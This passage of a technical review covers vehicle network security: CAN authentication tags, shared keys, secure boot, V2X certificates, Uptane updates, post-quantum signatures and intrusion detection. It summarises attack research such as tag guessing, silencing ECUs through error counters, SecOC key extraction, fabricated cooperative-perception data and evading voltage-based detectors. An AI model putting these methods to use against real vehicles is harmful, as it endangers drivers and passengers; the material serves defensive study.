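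The retry rule in step 5 helps the attacker, because a receiver that tests each message against four possible counter values allows four guesses per message. This cuts the average time to a correct guess to about 12 hours. A longer tag improves security far more than a stricter retry rule. At the same rate of guessing, guessing a 28-bit tag would take 31 days on average, and a 64-bit tag nearly six billion years.

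Limiting the number of failures is the easiest improvement. If a receiver tolerated only ten wrong tags an hour, the average time needed to guess a 24-bit tag would rise from 47 hours to about 190 years. But if the receiver ignores all further messages of that type after the tenth failure, an attacker can block genuine brake commands by sending ten bad tags. Raising an alarm is safer, since a hundred wrong tags a second would be very unusual in normal traffic.

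AUTOSAR notes that NIST, the US standards institute, generally considers tags of at least 64 bits sufficient against guessing, and that shorter tags need an expert's judgement for each use. A 24-bit tag seems defensible for a wheel-speed reading, because an attacker gets one false value through after two days of conspicuous failures, and the next genuine reading replaces it 10 milliseconds later. It is a poor choice for a command such as unlocking the doors, which an attacker needs to get through only once.

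Researchers have tried to strengthen the protection from short tags by having each one cover several recent messages, as in Mini-MAC, which was designed for CAN. The first tag gives a message weak protection at once, and later tags strengthen it. In *Take a Bite of the Reality Sandwich*, Wagner, Bauer and Henze (2022) found a serious weakness in these progressive codes. A tag that covers several messages is useless to a receiver that missed one of them, so an attacker who blocks two well-chosen messages can remove the protection from everything sent between them. The scheme they propose spreads each message's protection over tags that are further apart, so losing a few messages does less damage. The receiver must still be able to recover after acting on a forged message, which may be possible for a motor controller in a factory but not for a car that has braked hard on a motorway.

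### The shared key

The same key both makes and checks a tag. CAN is a broadcast network, so several ECUs usually need to check each message, and any of them could also forge it, however long the tag is.

When several devices in a vehicle share one key, a valid authentication tag shows that a message came from a member of the group but not from which one. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (Cena, Seno and Scanzio, 2025) gives the example of wheel speed, which is used by the anti-lock brakes, the dashboard and, in some cars, the multimedia system, which turns up the volume as the car goes faster. If these devices share a key and the owner installs a fake audio codec from a fraudulent site, the infected multimedia system can send the brakes false wheel speeds with valid tags.

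There are several ways out, and each has a cost:

- Separate keys for each pair of ECUs would confine the damage. But a sender with five receivers would need five tags, and at 24 bits each they add up to 120 bits, nearly two full CAN messages with no data in them.
- Digital signatures solve the problem in principle, because only the sender holds the private key. A receiver needs the complete signature, however, and a common type takes 64 bytes, or eight full messages. The computation is also too slow for small ECUs that send data every few milliseconds.
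- A central monitor can hold a different key for each ECU and check every message while it is still on the wires. If the tag is wrong, the monitor overwrites a 1 with a 0. The other ECUs detect an error and drop the message, so they need no keys to be protected. The monitor then holds every key on the bus and needs the best protection of all.
- A secure transceiver, a small chip between the ECU and the bus, watches for messages that carry its own ECU's identifiers. If another device sends one, the chip destroys it in the same way. Serag and colleagues consider this the most effective of the methods in which each ECU defends its own identifiers.

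Designers can also keep the groups that share a key small. If the multimedia system gets its speed reading from a gateway in a separate message, it never needs the key for the brakes. This adds little overhead where it is possible, but in any group with more than one receiver, a compromised receiver can still forge messages to the others.

### Origin authentication for newer networks

Newer in-vehicle networks have room for full-length authentication tags. MACsec is an established security layer for Ethernet, including 10BASE-T1S, which lets several ECUs share one cable at 10 megabits a second. CANsec, still in development, is a similar layer for CAN XL, the latest generation of CAN. Both protect each frame with a key that all members of a group share.

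Serag and colleagues checked both with ProVerif, a program that analyses security protocols mathematically. They modelled the set-ups specified or proposed for cars and tested whether an attacker could forge messages, replay old ones or read protected ones. Each attack succeeded from a compromised member of the group but not from an outsider without the key. When they added a hypothetical mechanism that immediately expelled the compromised ECU and gave the others new keys, the protection returned. Nobody has yet built a mechanism that fast for a vehicle, and it could act only once the compromise had been detected. The results apply only to the set-ups they modelled, and CANsec may still change.

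Cena and colleagues add proof of origin on top of MACsec and CANsec without slow signatures. Their method uses a hash function H, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The sender picks a random value K_n and applies H again and again:

K_(n−1) = H(K_n), K_(n−2) = H(K_(n−1)), and so on down to K_0.

The sender securely gives K_0 to all receivers and then uses the chain in the opposite order, sending K_1 with the first message and K_2 with the second. A receiver that knows K_1 checks K_2 by applying H to it and confirming that the result is K_1. The multimedia system in the earlier example can also perform this check, but it can't produce K_3 before the real sender reveals it. The ordinary group tag still protects the rest of the message.

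A lost message usually does little harm, because the receiver can apply H several times to bridge the gap. At the end of a chain, however, one message carries the start of the next chain, and if a receiver misses it, all later messages look false. The scheme therefore uses two chains in parallel, offset by half a length, so that one is always halfway through when the other ends.

Their realistic example uses chains of 1,024 keys. One message in 31 carries two keys instead of one, for an average of about 1.03 keys per message. The sender needs at least 32 kilobytes of memory, and the link survives losing 511 messages in a row, or about five seconds of messages sent every 10 milliseconds. With a stronger hash function, each key takes 32 bytes and adds 25.6 microseconds of transmission time at 10 megabits a second. That overhead is modest for CAN XL or Ethernet, but classic CAN cannot carry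 such a key because even a 16-byte key is twice the size of its payload.

All these figures come from calculation, and Cena and colleagues did not test the method on vehicle hardware. Each key travels in the message it authenticates, so an attacker who could hold a message back could take its key and attach it to a forgery. They argue that nobody can hold back a message on a shared cable, but this assumption may be too generous. Although an attacker cannot delay a message there, some compromised ECUs can destroy one in transit, possibly after reading the key. The scheme would need testing against such an attacker before anyone relied on it for brakes.

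### Keeping the key and the code safe

In *The CAN Injection attack* (2023), Tindell quotes an old saying: "Cryptography is a machine for turning any problem into a key management problem". Someone has to create the keys, install them at the factory, store them where an intruder can't read them and replace them when a part fails. Toyota's service bulletin *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020) tells mechanics that certain replacement ECUs can't communicate on the vehicle's network until someone writes a security key to them.

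A hardware security module (HSM) is a protected part of a chip that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations. The main processor sends it a message and receives an authentication tag, but never has access to the key. Many automotive chips follow a standard for such modules called Secure Hardware Extensions. Tindell notes that software can emulate an HSM on older chips, so a firmware update could add authentication to cars already on the road. A key in ordinary memory is easier to steal, but this would still be an improvement for a car with no authentication.

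The module protects the key only from copying. An intruder who takes over the software on an ECU can still use the module to generate valid tags, so receivers will accept the forged messages as real. Because the intruder can't copy the key to another device, this ability ends when someone restores the ECU.

So the ECU also has to refuse to run altered software. Secure boot does this with a chain of checks. When the ECU starts, it first runs a small program in memory that nobody can rewrite. This program uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on the next piece of software, and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece checks the next in the same way until the whole system has started. The first program and the keys it relies on are the root of trust, since nothing checks them. The Jeep's CAN chip did not check its software this way.

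Toyota's experience shows why a vehicle needs both kinds of protection. The 2021 RAV4 Prime, a plug-in version of the model stolen from Tabor, was one of the first cars with SecOC. In *My car, My keys* (2024), Melching and Hogan described how they obtained the secret keys of a 2021 car by attacking its power-steering ECU, without breaking the cryptography itself. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys From A 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) identifies the car as the RAV4 Prime. Melching and Hogan wanted to run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and objected that SecOC keeps owners from adding equipment that the manufacturer has not approved.

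Later cars store their keys in HSMs, and the known ways of extracting keys do not generally work on them, according to the community notes *Toyota's Sword in Rock situation*. In August 2026, however, a contributor published altered firmware that makes one power-steering unit skip the SecOC check, so the unit no longer uses the key, which stays secret. Experimenters have since achieved some steering control on two newer models. A sound secure boot would have rejected the altered firmware.

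Secure boot checks software only at start-up, so it cannot detect an attacker who later exploits a programming error in correctly signed code. Detecting such an attack requires checks on the running software, which take more computing resources.

### Attacks that need no forged message

Serag and colleagues give the broadest picture of what these protections achieve on CAN. They began with 28 papers from leading security conferences, followed the citations in both directions, and kept the earliest paper for each distinct idea. Of the 150 papers selected, 107 propose defences. Integrity, meaning protection from false or altered messages, is the main subject of 88 papers, confidentiality of 19 and availability of only 5, with a few papers counted more than once. These figures describe the variety of ideas better than the amount of research, because the selection leaves out papers that repeat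 an earlier idea.

The review groups the many attackers in this literature into three types. The by-the-rules attacker controls the software of an ECU, perhaps remotely, but its CAN hardware still enforces the protocol. The bit-banger controls individual bits on the wires and can interrupt other devices' messages halfway. This once required special equipment, but researchers have since shown that remote attackers can do it with the ordinary chips in many ECUs. The "down-to-earth" attacker has physical access, attaches custom equipment and can also manipulate the voltages. Some defences look effective only against the by-the-rules attacker. For example, a protocol rule that silences misbehaving devices cannot stop a device that ignores the protocol.

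Seven of ten types of attack on integrity have an effective defence, meaning one that prevents most forms of the attack at moderate cost. These defences include message authentication, secure transceivers and detectors that recognise an ECU by its voltage or timing. The most important gap is false data from the rightful sender. If an intruder controls the brake ECU and makes it report a wrong value under its own identifier, the message is still cryptographically authentic.

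Cryptography does much less to protect availability. An attacker can flood the bus with high-priority messages, and CAN's arbitration rule then makes every other ECU wait. Another attack abuses CAN's protection against faulty devices. An ECU adds 8 to a counter each time one of its transmissions fails, and it leaves the bus when the counter passes 255. This rule is sensible for a broken ECU, but an attacker who spoils 32 messages in a row can use it to silence a healthy one. Cryptography doesn't help against either attack because the receiver never gets a message whose tag it could check.

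The review lists four availability attacks on the CAN controller, the hardware that enforces the protocol, and finds no effective defence against any of them. Some defences do work within limits. If the attacker follows the protocol, a defender can use the controller's error counter to force the attacking ECU off the bus, which stops flooding quite well. This fails against an attacker who bypasses the controller and writes bits directly to the bus, and it would be dangerous if the attacking ECU also ran the brakes. Defences that stop stronger attackers either put a guardian chip between every ECU and the bus or use relays to cut off the affected stretch of wire. Both need extensive new hardware, and the relays may disconnect uncompromised ECUs along with the attacking one.

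### Would a newer bus solve the problem?

Some engineers conclude that CAN must be replaced, but others disagree. Cena and colleagues lean towards replacement when they write that next-generation networks prevent CAN injection, or at least consistently hinder it. Serag and colleagues disagree that CAN must be replaced. They traced the attacks and the missing defences to twelve root causes and found that only two, CAN's error handling and its way of sampling bits, are specific to the CAN family. The others come from sharing one cable, from weak software in the ECUs or from the vehicle around them.

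They then read the standards for three likely successors and compared them on ten of the root causes and fourteen of the attacks. For contrast, they added a hypothetical ideal bus with a separate protected channel for each sender and a quick way to expel intruders.

| Network | Root causes shared at least in part (of 10) | Attacks likely to carry over (of 14) | Attacks still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
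| CAN FD | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| CAN XL, error handling on | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| CAN XL, error handling off | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| 10BASE-T1S | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Ideal bus | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Moving to a newer bus can remove defences. On classic CAN, a monitor can destroy a forged message because a 0 overrides a 1, and it can use the error counter to force a flooding ECU off the bus. 10BASE-T1S has no equivalent of either defence, so masquerading and flooding may be harder to stop there. On CAN XL, a compromised ECU can switch off its own error handling to avoid being forced off the bus.

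These comparisons are predictions based on reading the standards, and the paper did not test the attacks on the newer networks. It reports that a 2026 formal analysis of CAN XL, partly by the same researchers, confirmed several of these predictions and found new weaknesses.

The two views concern different attackers, so they conflict less than they seem to. A thief at the headlight wiring has no key, so MACsec or CANsec would keep the thief out, as Cena and colleagues say. SecOC on an ordinary CAN bus would too, if it covered the right messages. But a compromised ECU inside the group has the key on any of these networks. The better argument for replacing CAN is message size. A CAN FD message holds up to 64 bytes, so a full 16-byte tag leaves 48 for data, and the 47-hour guessing calculation no longer matters.

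Six of the fourteen attacks would still work on the ideal bus. They include tampering with an ECU's memory, getting past weak authentication in the diagnostic system and sending false data from a compromised sensor or brake unit. No bus can prevent the last of these, because false data can be well formed, on time and correctly authenticated. The only evidence against it is then that it does not fit what the rest of the vehicle is doing.

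## How does a vehicle know that messages and updates from outside can be trusted?

Inside a vehicle, the manufacturer can install the same secret key in every ECU that needs it. But two cars that meet at a junction have no key in common, and a secret shared by every car in the country would soon leak. V2X messages and software updates therefore rely on digital signatures. To trust a signature, the receiver must know that the public key used to check it belongs to a legitimate sender. An authority confirms this in a certificate, a short file that it signs.

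### Signing a V2X message

A car with V2X broadcasts a safety message up to ten times a second, giving the time and the car's position, speed and recent path. Under the IEEE 1609.2 standard, the car signs each message with ECDSA, an algorithm based on elliptic curves. The receiver checks the signature against the sender's certificate, then checks that certificate against the authority that issued it, and so on up to a root authority it already trusts. The certificate also lists what its holder may send, so a private car can't announce traffic-light timings.

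If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around town. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS), designed for the United States, gives each car many certificates instead. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes how the car's V2X unit enrols in a secure environment at the start of its life and receives an enrolment certificate. The car uses this certificate only to request pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier. It gets enough of these for one to three years, with at least 20 for each week, and switches between them, for example every five minutes.

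An earlier trial gave each car a new certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 a year, which took too much storage. Issuing 20 a week takes far less, but all 20 are valid at the same time, so someone who takes over one car can pose as 20. Even at that rate, 300 million vehicles need about 300 billion certificates a year.

To avoid generating and uploading thousands of public keys, the car sends a single starting value. It picks a secret number a and sends A = aG, where G is a fixed point on the elliptic curve, together with a function f. A registration authority then computes a public key for each certificate i,

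B_i = A + f(i)G,

and a separate certificate authority adds a random amount c_i G before issuing the certificate. The matching private key is a + f(i) + c_i. Only the car can compute it, because only the car knows a. The registration authority knows which car made the request but can't recognise the finished certificates, while the certificate authority writes the certificates but doesn't know who gets them. Different organisations have to run the two, so that no single insider can track a car.

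### Catching a bad sender

The same privacy protects a car that sends false messages. Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car that reports its position three metres too far to the left, which triggers warnings in oncoming traffic. Other cars can report it to a misbehaviour authority, but ten reports about ten pseudonyms might concern ten faulty cars or just one. To find out, the authority would have to link certificates, which the system is built to prevent.

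The compromise is to allow limited, controlled linking of certificates. Two other organisations, the linkage authorities, each hold part of the information that connects a car's certificates. The misbehaviour authority can ask one of them whether two certificates belong to the same car and get a yes or no. Brecht and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests, recording each one and auditing the records. Stricter limits protect drivers better from misuse but make it slower to identify a car sending false positions.

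Once the authority has identified the car, it must tell every other car to ignore it. Listing each certificate would take up to 20 × 52 × 3 = 3,120 entries for one car with a three-year supply. The SCMS instead derives a value in each certificate from two secret seeds, one from each linkage authority, and computes each week's seed from the previous one with a hash function:

s(i) = H(authority's ID, s(i−1)).

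To revoke a car from week i, the misbehaviour authority publishes both of the car's seeds for that week. From these, other cars can compute the later seeds and recognise all the revoked car's future certificates. They can't compute the earlier seeds, so the car's past trips stay private. A list of 10,000 revoked cars takes up about 400 kilobytes.

All this takes time, because reports have to accumulate and the list has to reach cars that may rarely be online. Brecht and colleagues also relied on a risk assessment that assumed V2X would only warn drivers. It found no direct risk to life from hacking the credential system, because a driver who gets a false warning still decides whether to brake. That conclusion doesn't apply to a self-driving vehicle that brakes in response to a V2X message.

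### Signed but false

Like the authentication tags inside the vehicle, a valid signature shows who sent a message but not whether it is true. This matters most in shared perception, where vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects round corners. They can share raw LiDAR points (early fusion), the intermediate output of a neural network (intermediate fusion) or finished lists of objects (late fusion). An attacker who controls one participating car can falsify its data before the car signs it.

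*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024) tested this in 300 simulated scenarios for adding a fake vehicle and 300 for hiding a real one. Each involved three to five cooperating cars, one of them hostile. The attacks succeeded in 86 to 99 per cent of scenarios against early and intermediate fusion. The criterion for a fake vehicle was generous, since the detected object only had to overlap the intended spot. But in a replay of data recorded with three real cars on a test track, the driving software Baidu Apollo stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there.

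Late fusion gave very different results. Adding a fake object succeeded almost every time, because the attacker just puts it on the list. Hiding a real object succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of scenarios, because the object stays on the list if even one honest car reports it.

Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), has each car also share a map that marks the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. The system raises an alarm if perception detects a vehicle where an honest car's map shows free road, or detects none where that map shows occupied space. The paper's headline figure is 91.5 per cent of attacks detected at a false positive rate of 3 per cent, but its detailed results show lower detection rates of 81 to 84 per cent for each type of attack, with false positive rates of 2 to 6 per cent. The check took 92 milliseconds, which fits within one LiDAR cycle.

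CAD can't check a spot that no honest car sees. In the simulations, honest cars covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but they would cover less on a road where few cars share data. The places they miss also tend to be the blind spots that make sharing useful.

A newer attack, described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), avoids the contradiction that CAD checks for. It shifts a real vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre in each frame, rather than adding or removing a vehicle, so that the victim's software predicts that the shifted vehicle is about to change lanes. The false position mostly overlaps the true one, and CAD caught only 5 to 13 per cent of these attacks. In a driving simulator, the victim braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost about half its speed on average. When the attack instead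 moved a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane, the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 runs.

They also built a detector, PoseGuard, which compares different cars' data only around the objects that matter for the next manoeuvre. It caught 58 to 84 per cent of attacks in simulated data and about half in data from real roads, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If that rate applied to each frame separately, a system running at ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

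These figures do not show that PoseGuard mainly detects amplification, which the attack uses to make its false data outweigh data from the honest cars. Without amplification, the attack still moved the object to roughly the intended place in 42 to 68 per cent of single simulated frames, while PoseGuard's detection rate fell to between 9 and 15 per cent. An attacker who knows about the detector could therefore skip amplification, accept a lower success rate and usually escape detection.

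A vehicle could ignore shared data wherever its own sensors see well enough, which would stop these small shifts of nearby vehicles. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to do that without missing objects hidden from the vehicle's own sensors. The late-fusion result suggests a more modest rule, under which another car's data may add an object but never remove one the vehicle has detected itself. An attacker could then still cause needless braking but would find it harder to cause a collision with something in plain view.

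### Installing an update

An update can replace the software that makes all these decisions, so its signature matters even more. If a manufacturer signed everything with one key, whoever stole it could install software on every car of that make. Uptane, which *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls the current industry standard for over-the-air updates, divides the authority between two servers and several keys. The image repository holds the software the manufacturer has released, and the director repository decides which of it each car should install. Both servers have four signing roles:

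- Root signs the list of valid keys for all the roles and can revoke them.
- Targets signs the size and hash of each piece of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
- Snapshot signs a statement of which files belong to the same release.
- Timestamp signs a short, frequent statement of whether anything is new.

The root keys should stay offline, on equipment with no internet connection, and each role can require several people's signatures, as *ASSURED* (2018) explains. An update for the brake ECU then proceeds as follows:

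1. Each ECU signs a report of the software it is running. A more powerful primary ECU collects the reports and sends them to the director.
2. The director signs a list of the software this particular car should install.
3. The primary gets the time from a secure source, so that nobody can pass off an expired file as current. It then checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files in turn.
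4. It checks the same four files from the image repository and confirms that both servers describe the software identically.
5. It rejects anything with a lower version number than it has already accepted. This prevents rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old version with a known flaw and a genuine signature.
6. It passes the software to the brake ECU, which repeats the checks. An ECU with little computing power does only a partial verification, using the director's list.

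The table shows how much protection survives when an attacker steals a key.

| Stolen key | What the attacker can do | What still protects the car |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide a new update from cars whose connection the attacker controls | The attacker can't sign new software |
| All the director's keys except root | Withhold updates or choose a bad combination of genuine software | An ECU that checks both servers rejects altered software |
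| Targets key of the image repository | Sign malicious software | The director doesn't list it, so cars don't install it |
| One of several root keys | Nothing alone | The other key holders can replace it |

If a key is stolen, the holders of the root keys sign a new list without it. The weakest point is an ECU that does only partial verification, because an attacker who has the director's keys and has taken over the primary ECU could give it malicious software.

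*Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two studies that found early versions of Uptane open to rollback because the car didn't check enough during installation. Since then, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025), Boureanu has produced a symbolic proof of Uptane 2.0. Such a proof assumes the cryptography is perfect and covers the logic of the protocol, so it can't rule out programming errors. Other researchers have verified parts of the client's code on a small test computer. Neither kind of proof helps if someone adds malicious code to the software before the manufacturer signs it.

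### Manufacturers' web servers

Attackers don't need any of these keys if they can log in to the manufacturer's server. Many owners can unlock or start their car from a phone app, which sends a request to that server. The server then sends a command to the car over a protected connection, and the car carries it out. If the server accepts an attacker's request as the owner's, the command it sends to the car is still authentic.

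In 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and three colleagues showed that they could take over the remote functions of many Kia cars using only the licence plate number. Kia's dealer website let them register as a dealer and make themselves the account holder of someone else's car. In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah described a similar problem at Subaru. They reset an employee's password on an internal portal without confirmation, then got past the second login check because only the web browser enforced it. This let them unlock and start cars and look up a year of location history. Both companies fixed the flaws.

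These mistakes keep recurring. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* reports a flaw, since patched, that affected every connected vehicle from two large manufacturers. The causes were login details written into the software and a multi-factor check that attackers could bypass. In July, *Запирай двери, глуши двигатели* (Antipov, 2026) reported a flaw that let outsiders lock the doors and stop the engines of rental cars. Attacks on cloud servers deserve more attention from researchers. Sghaier and colleagues point out that several earlier surveys of vehicle security left them out.

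None of these cases involved a robotaxi fleet or let anyone control the steering. But a robotaxi operator's server has more authority than a phone app because it also controls where the vehicles go. Someone who took it over could send a whole fleet to one junction without forging any messages. Uptane's approach of requiring two servers to agree would also help with commands, at least those that affect many vehicles at once. Each vehicle can enforce its own limits too, such as rejecting any command to switch off the engine while the vehicle is moving, whoever sends it.

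### Signatures that outlast their algorithm

Vehicles stay in use for nearly 15 years and roadside units for up to 20, according to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), so a car sold today may still be on the road in 2041. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break ECDSA by working out private keys from public ones. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants national security systems to finish moving by 2035 to post-quantum algorithms, which should resist such a computer. The authentication tags inside the car are less exposed because they use secret keys and a different kind of mathematics.

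A car must therefore be able to change its algorithms during its life. The replacement arrives as an update signed with the old algorithm, so the change has to happen before anyone can forge that signature. The program that starts secure boot can't change, so its algorithm has to last as long as the car. The SCMS lets a car enrol again with new algorithms, but its method for deriving many keys from one depends on elliptic curves and would need a new design. Trust in the system's root authorities depends on votes by "electors", each of which may use a different algorithm. With five electors, the system can survive the loss of two.

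For V2X, the main obstacle is message size. Abrar and colleagues calculated the size of a safety message with the signature algorithms chosen by NIST. One message in five carries the full certificate, and the other four carry an 8-byte reference to it. The current US radio profile limits each message to 2,481 bytes.

| Algorithm | Signature (bytes) | Message with reference (bytes) | Message with full certificate (bytes) |
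|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 139 | 301 |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 741 | 1,735 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2,495 | 3,904 |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 7,856 | 7,931 | 8,060 |

ML-DSA-44 exceeds the limit by 14 bytes even in its shorter form. Only Falcon-512 fits, but NIST had not finished standardising it by the summer of 2026.

Falcon signatures fit into a message, but they can cause too many messages to be lost in heavier traffic. Abrar and colleagues simulated traffic at a junction. Safety applications there need at least 90 per cent of messages to arrive. With ten vehicles per kilometre and a clear line of sight, 92.8 per cent of messages arrived with Falcon and 94.9 per cent with ECDSA. With twenty vehicles per kilometre, Falcon's rate fell to 79.9 per cent, while ECDSA's was 95.4. Each Falcon message takes up 40 per cent of the channel's capacity in its time slot, so messages collide. When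 buildings blocked the signal, neither algorithm reached 90 per cent. The exact traffic density at which Falcon falls below 90 per cent is uncertain, because the simulator left out some of the radio profile's rules, including one that would make Falcon's longest messages take up even more of the channel.

Computing speed is a smaller problem. Abrar and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Sinell and others in which an automotive processor verified Falcon signatures fast enough for V2X, though key generation times varied widely. Still, no commercial V2X unit supports post-quantum signatures in its production software.

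One way to manage the transition is a hybrid certificate, which combines an old and a new algorithm so that a forger must break both. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) compared several combinations against a stricter limit of 1,400 bytes, and only those with Falcon could fit. Abrar and colleagues suggest instead that cars use Falcon in light traffic and switch to ECDSA when the channel is busy. This would keep messages arriving, but a receiver that accepts either algorithm is only as secure as the weaker one, because a forger could choose to use ECDSA.

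Signature size is not a problem for updates. Eight ML-DSA-44 signatures, one for each role on each of Uptane's two servers, total about 19 kilobytes, which is negligible compared with the software itself. Manufacturers can therefore protect updates and server connections long before V2X is ready.

### The announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

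US agencies had issued warnings three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA warned in a notice of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether elliptic curves are affected.

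V2X signatures depend on elliptic curves, so the announcement does not establish whether they are broken or safe. The assurance about NIST's standards covers ML-DSA, which is too large for V2X, but does not explicitly cover Falcon, whose standard is unfinished. This omission is not evidence of a flaw in Falcon.

Plans that aim for 2035 assume that the danger will come from quantum computers, whose progress people can follow, but a mathematical discovery can come without warning. Carmakers would need longer to respond than an internet company, which can replace its algorithms within months, because they have to update millions of cars, some with hardware that can't run the new algorithms. If someone learned to forge ECDSA signatures, revoking certificates would not help, because the forger could create new certificates at will. Vehicles would then have to stop acting on V2X messages unless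 their own sensors confirmed them.

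## How well does intrusion detection find what cryptography lets through?

An intrusion detection system may detect a false speed that a compromised brake ECU sends with a valid authentication tag, because it compares messages with normal traffic or with the car's physical behaviour. Detectors differ mainly in whether they measure message timing, message content, the sender's electrical signal or the car's motion. Many score above 99 per cent on popular datasets, but their scores often fall sharply when researchers test the same methods on other cars. On a busy network, even a tiny false positive rate produces many false alarms.

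### Message timing

Most CAN messages repeat on a fixed schedule. *Covert Channel-Based Transmitter Authentication in Controller Area Networks* (Ying, Bernieri and colleagues, 2019) reports that all 89 types of message on a 2016 Chevrolet Camaro were periodic, with intervals from 10 milliseconds to 5 seconds. A timing detector stores the normal interval for each identifier and raises an alarm when a message comes much too early or not at all. It catches forged messages inserted between genuine ones, flooding, and an ECU that suddenly stops sending. It misses an intruder who silences the real sender and then sends forged messages on the same schedule.

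A finer version of the method recognises the sender by its clock. ECUs on a CAN bus don't synchronise their clocks, and each runs slightly fast or slow. If the sender's clock differs from the receiver's by a fraction S, messages sent every T seconds arrive on average

T / (1 + S)

seconds apart. With T = 10 milliseconds and S = 100 parts per million, the interval is 9.999 milliseconds. A difference of one microsecond disappears in the noise of a single message, but it adds up to 100 microseconds every second, and the detector can measure that trend.

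Other researchers have shown that an attacker can defeat this check by adjusting its sending times to match the victim's clock. Ying and colleagues therefore have each ECU deliberately vary its timing to transmit an authentication code. An attacker would need the secret key to copy the pattern. The code takes up no space in the messages, but a hijacked ECU can still authenticate its own false readings.

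### Message content

A content detector examines the values in the messages. Simple rules check whether an identifier exists, the message has the right length and the value is in a plausible range. Machine-learning detectors learn from recordings of normal driving to predict the next message, or to compress and reconstruct a series of recent ones. The difference between the model's output and the real message is the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

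What counts as unusual depends on the message. Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026), in *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, calculate 14 statistics about the timing and content of recent messages with each identifier. They then express each statistic x as its distance from that identifier's own normal mean μ, in standard deviations σ:

r = (x − μ) / σ.

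They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Adding this step to an off-the-shelf anomaly detector raised F1 from 0 to 0.992 for forged engine-speed messages on a Hyundai Sonata.

Content detectors can catch a masquerade attack with perfect timing if the forged values jump or contradict other messages. They struggle when the values look ordinary, for example when an attacker replays a genuine recording at the wrong moment. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested six detectors against such replays, leaving the message timing undisturbed. The best detector caught 36 per cent of the replayed messages, and one that examines each message separately caught almost none.

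### The electrical fingerprint

When an ECU sends a 0, its transceiver puts about 2 volts across the two wires of the bus, and the exact voltage varies slightly from one chip to the next. A voltage detector samples this voltage during each message and calculates features such as the mean and variance. It compares them with the stored profile of the ECU that normally sends the message's identifier, and a mismatch triggers an alarm. Malicious software can't change the electronics of the ECU it runs on, so this method can catch a masquerade attack even when the forged messages have the right timing and content.

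Fingerprinting can't catch an ECU that sends false data under its own identifier, because the fingerprint is correct. *CANOA* (Thakur, Moreno and Fischmeister, 2020) instead measures each ECU's power consumption, which another device can't imitate, but acknowledges the same limitation.

Voltage profiles also drift with temperature and age. *Evading Voltage-Based Intrusion Detection on Automotive CAN* (Bhatia, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports that one detector tolerates changes of only up to 6 °C and that another predicts poorly beyond 10 °C. Such detectors must therefore relearn the profiles often, perhaps daily, and an attacker can exploit this. An attacker who distorts the measurements a little at each update can gradually move the stored profile away from the real one without making any single change large enough to trigger an alarm.

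Some designs protect the relearning with message authentication codes, so that the detector learns only from genuine messages. Bhatia and colleagues found a way round this using two compromised ECUs. During relearning, one of them transmits at the same moment as the victim, and the detector stores their combined voltage as the victim's profile. Later, the second compromised ECU sends a forged message while the first transmits along with it, and their combined voltage matches the corrupted profile. In tests on real CAN buses, including three in two cars, the forgeries got past one detector 90 per cent of the time and another every time.

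Their remedy is for each ECU to randomise part of its message identifiers during relearning, so that an attacker can't transmit at exactly the same time. This added at most 13 per cent to bus traffic and 50 microseconds to message delays, and only while the detector was learning. *Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (Ahmed, Juliato and Gutierrez, 2021) deals with a different attacker, a hidden hardware component that imitates another ECU's voltage. Its method reached an F1 score above 0.994 in tests in the laboratory and on a moving vehicle.

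### Agreement with the physics of the car

To catch the brake ECU that reports a false speed under its own identifier, a detector can compare the report with an independent estimate. Suppose the car estimates its speed from LiDAR and an accelerometer ten times a second. At check k, the residual is

r_k = |reported speed − predicted speed|.

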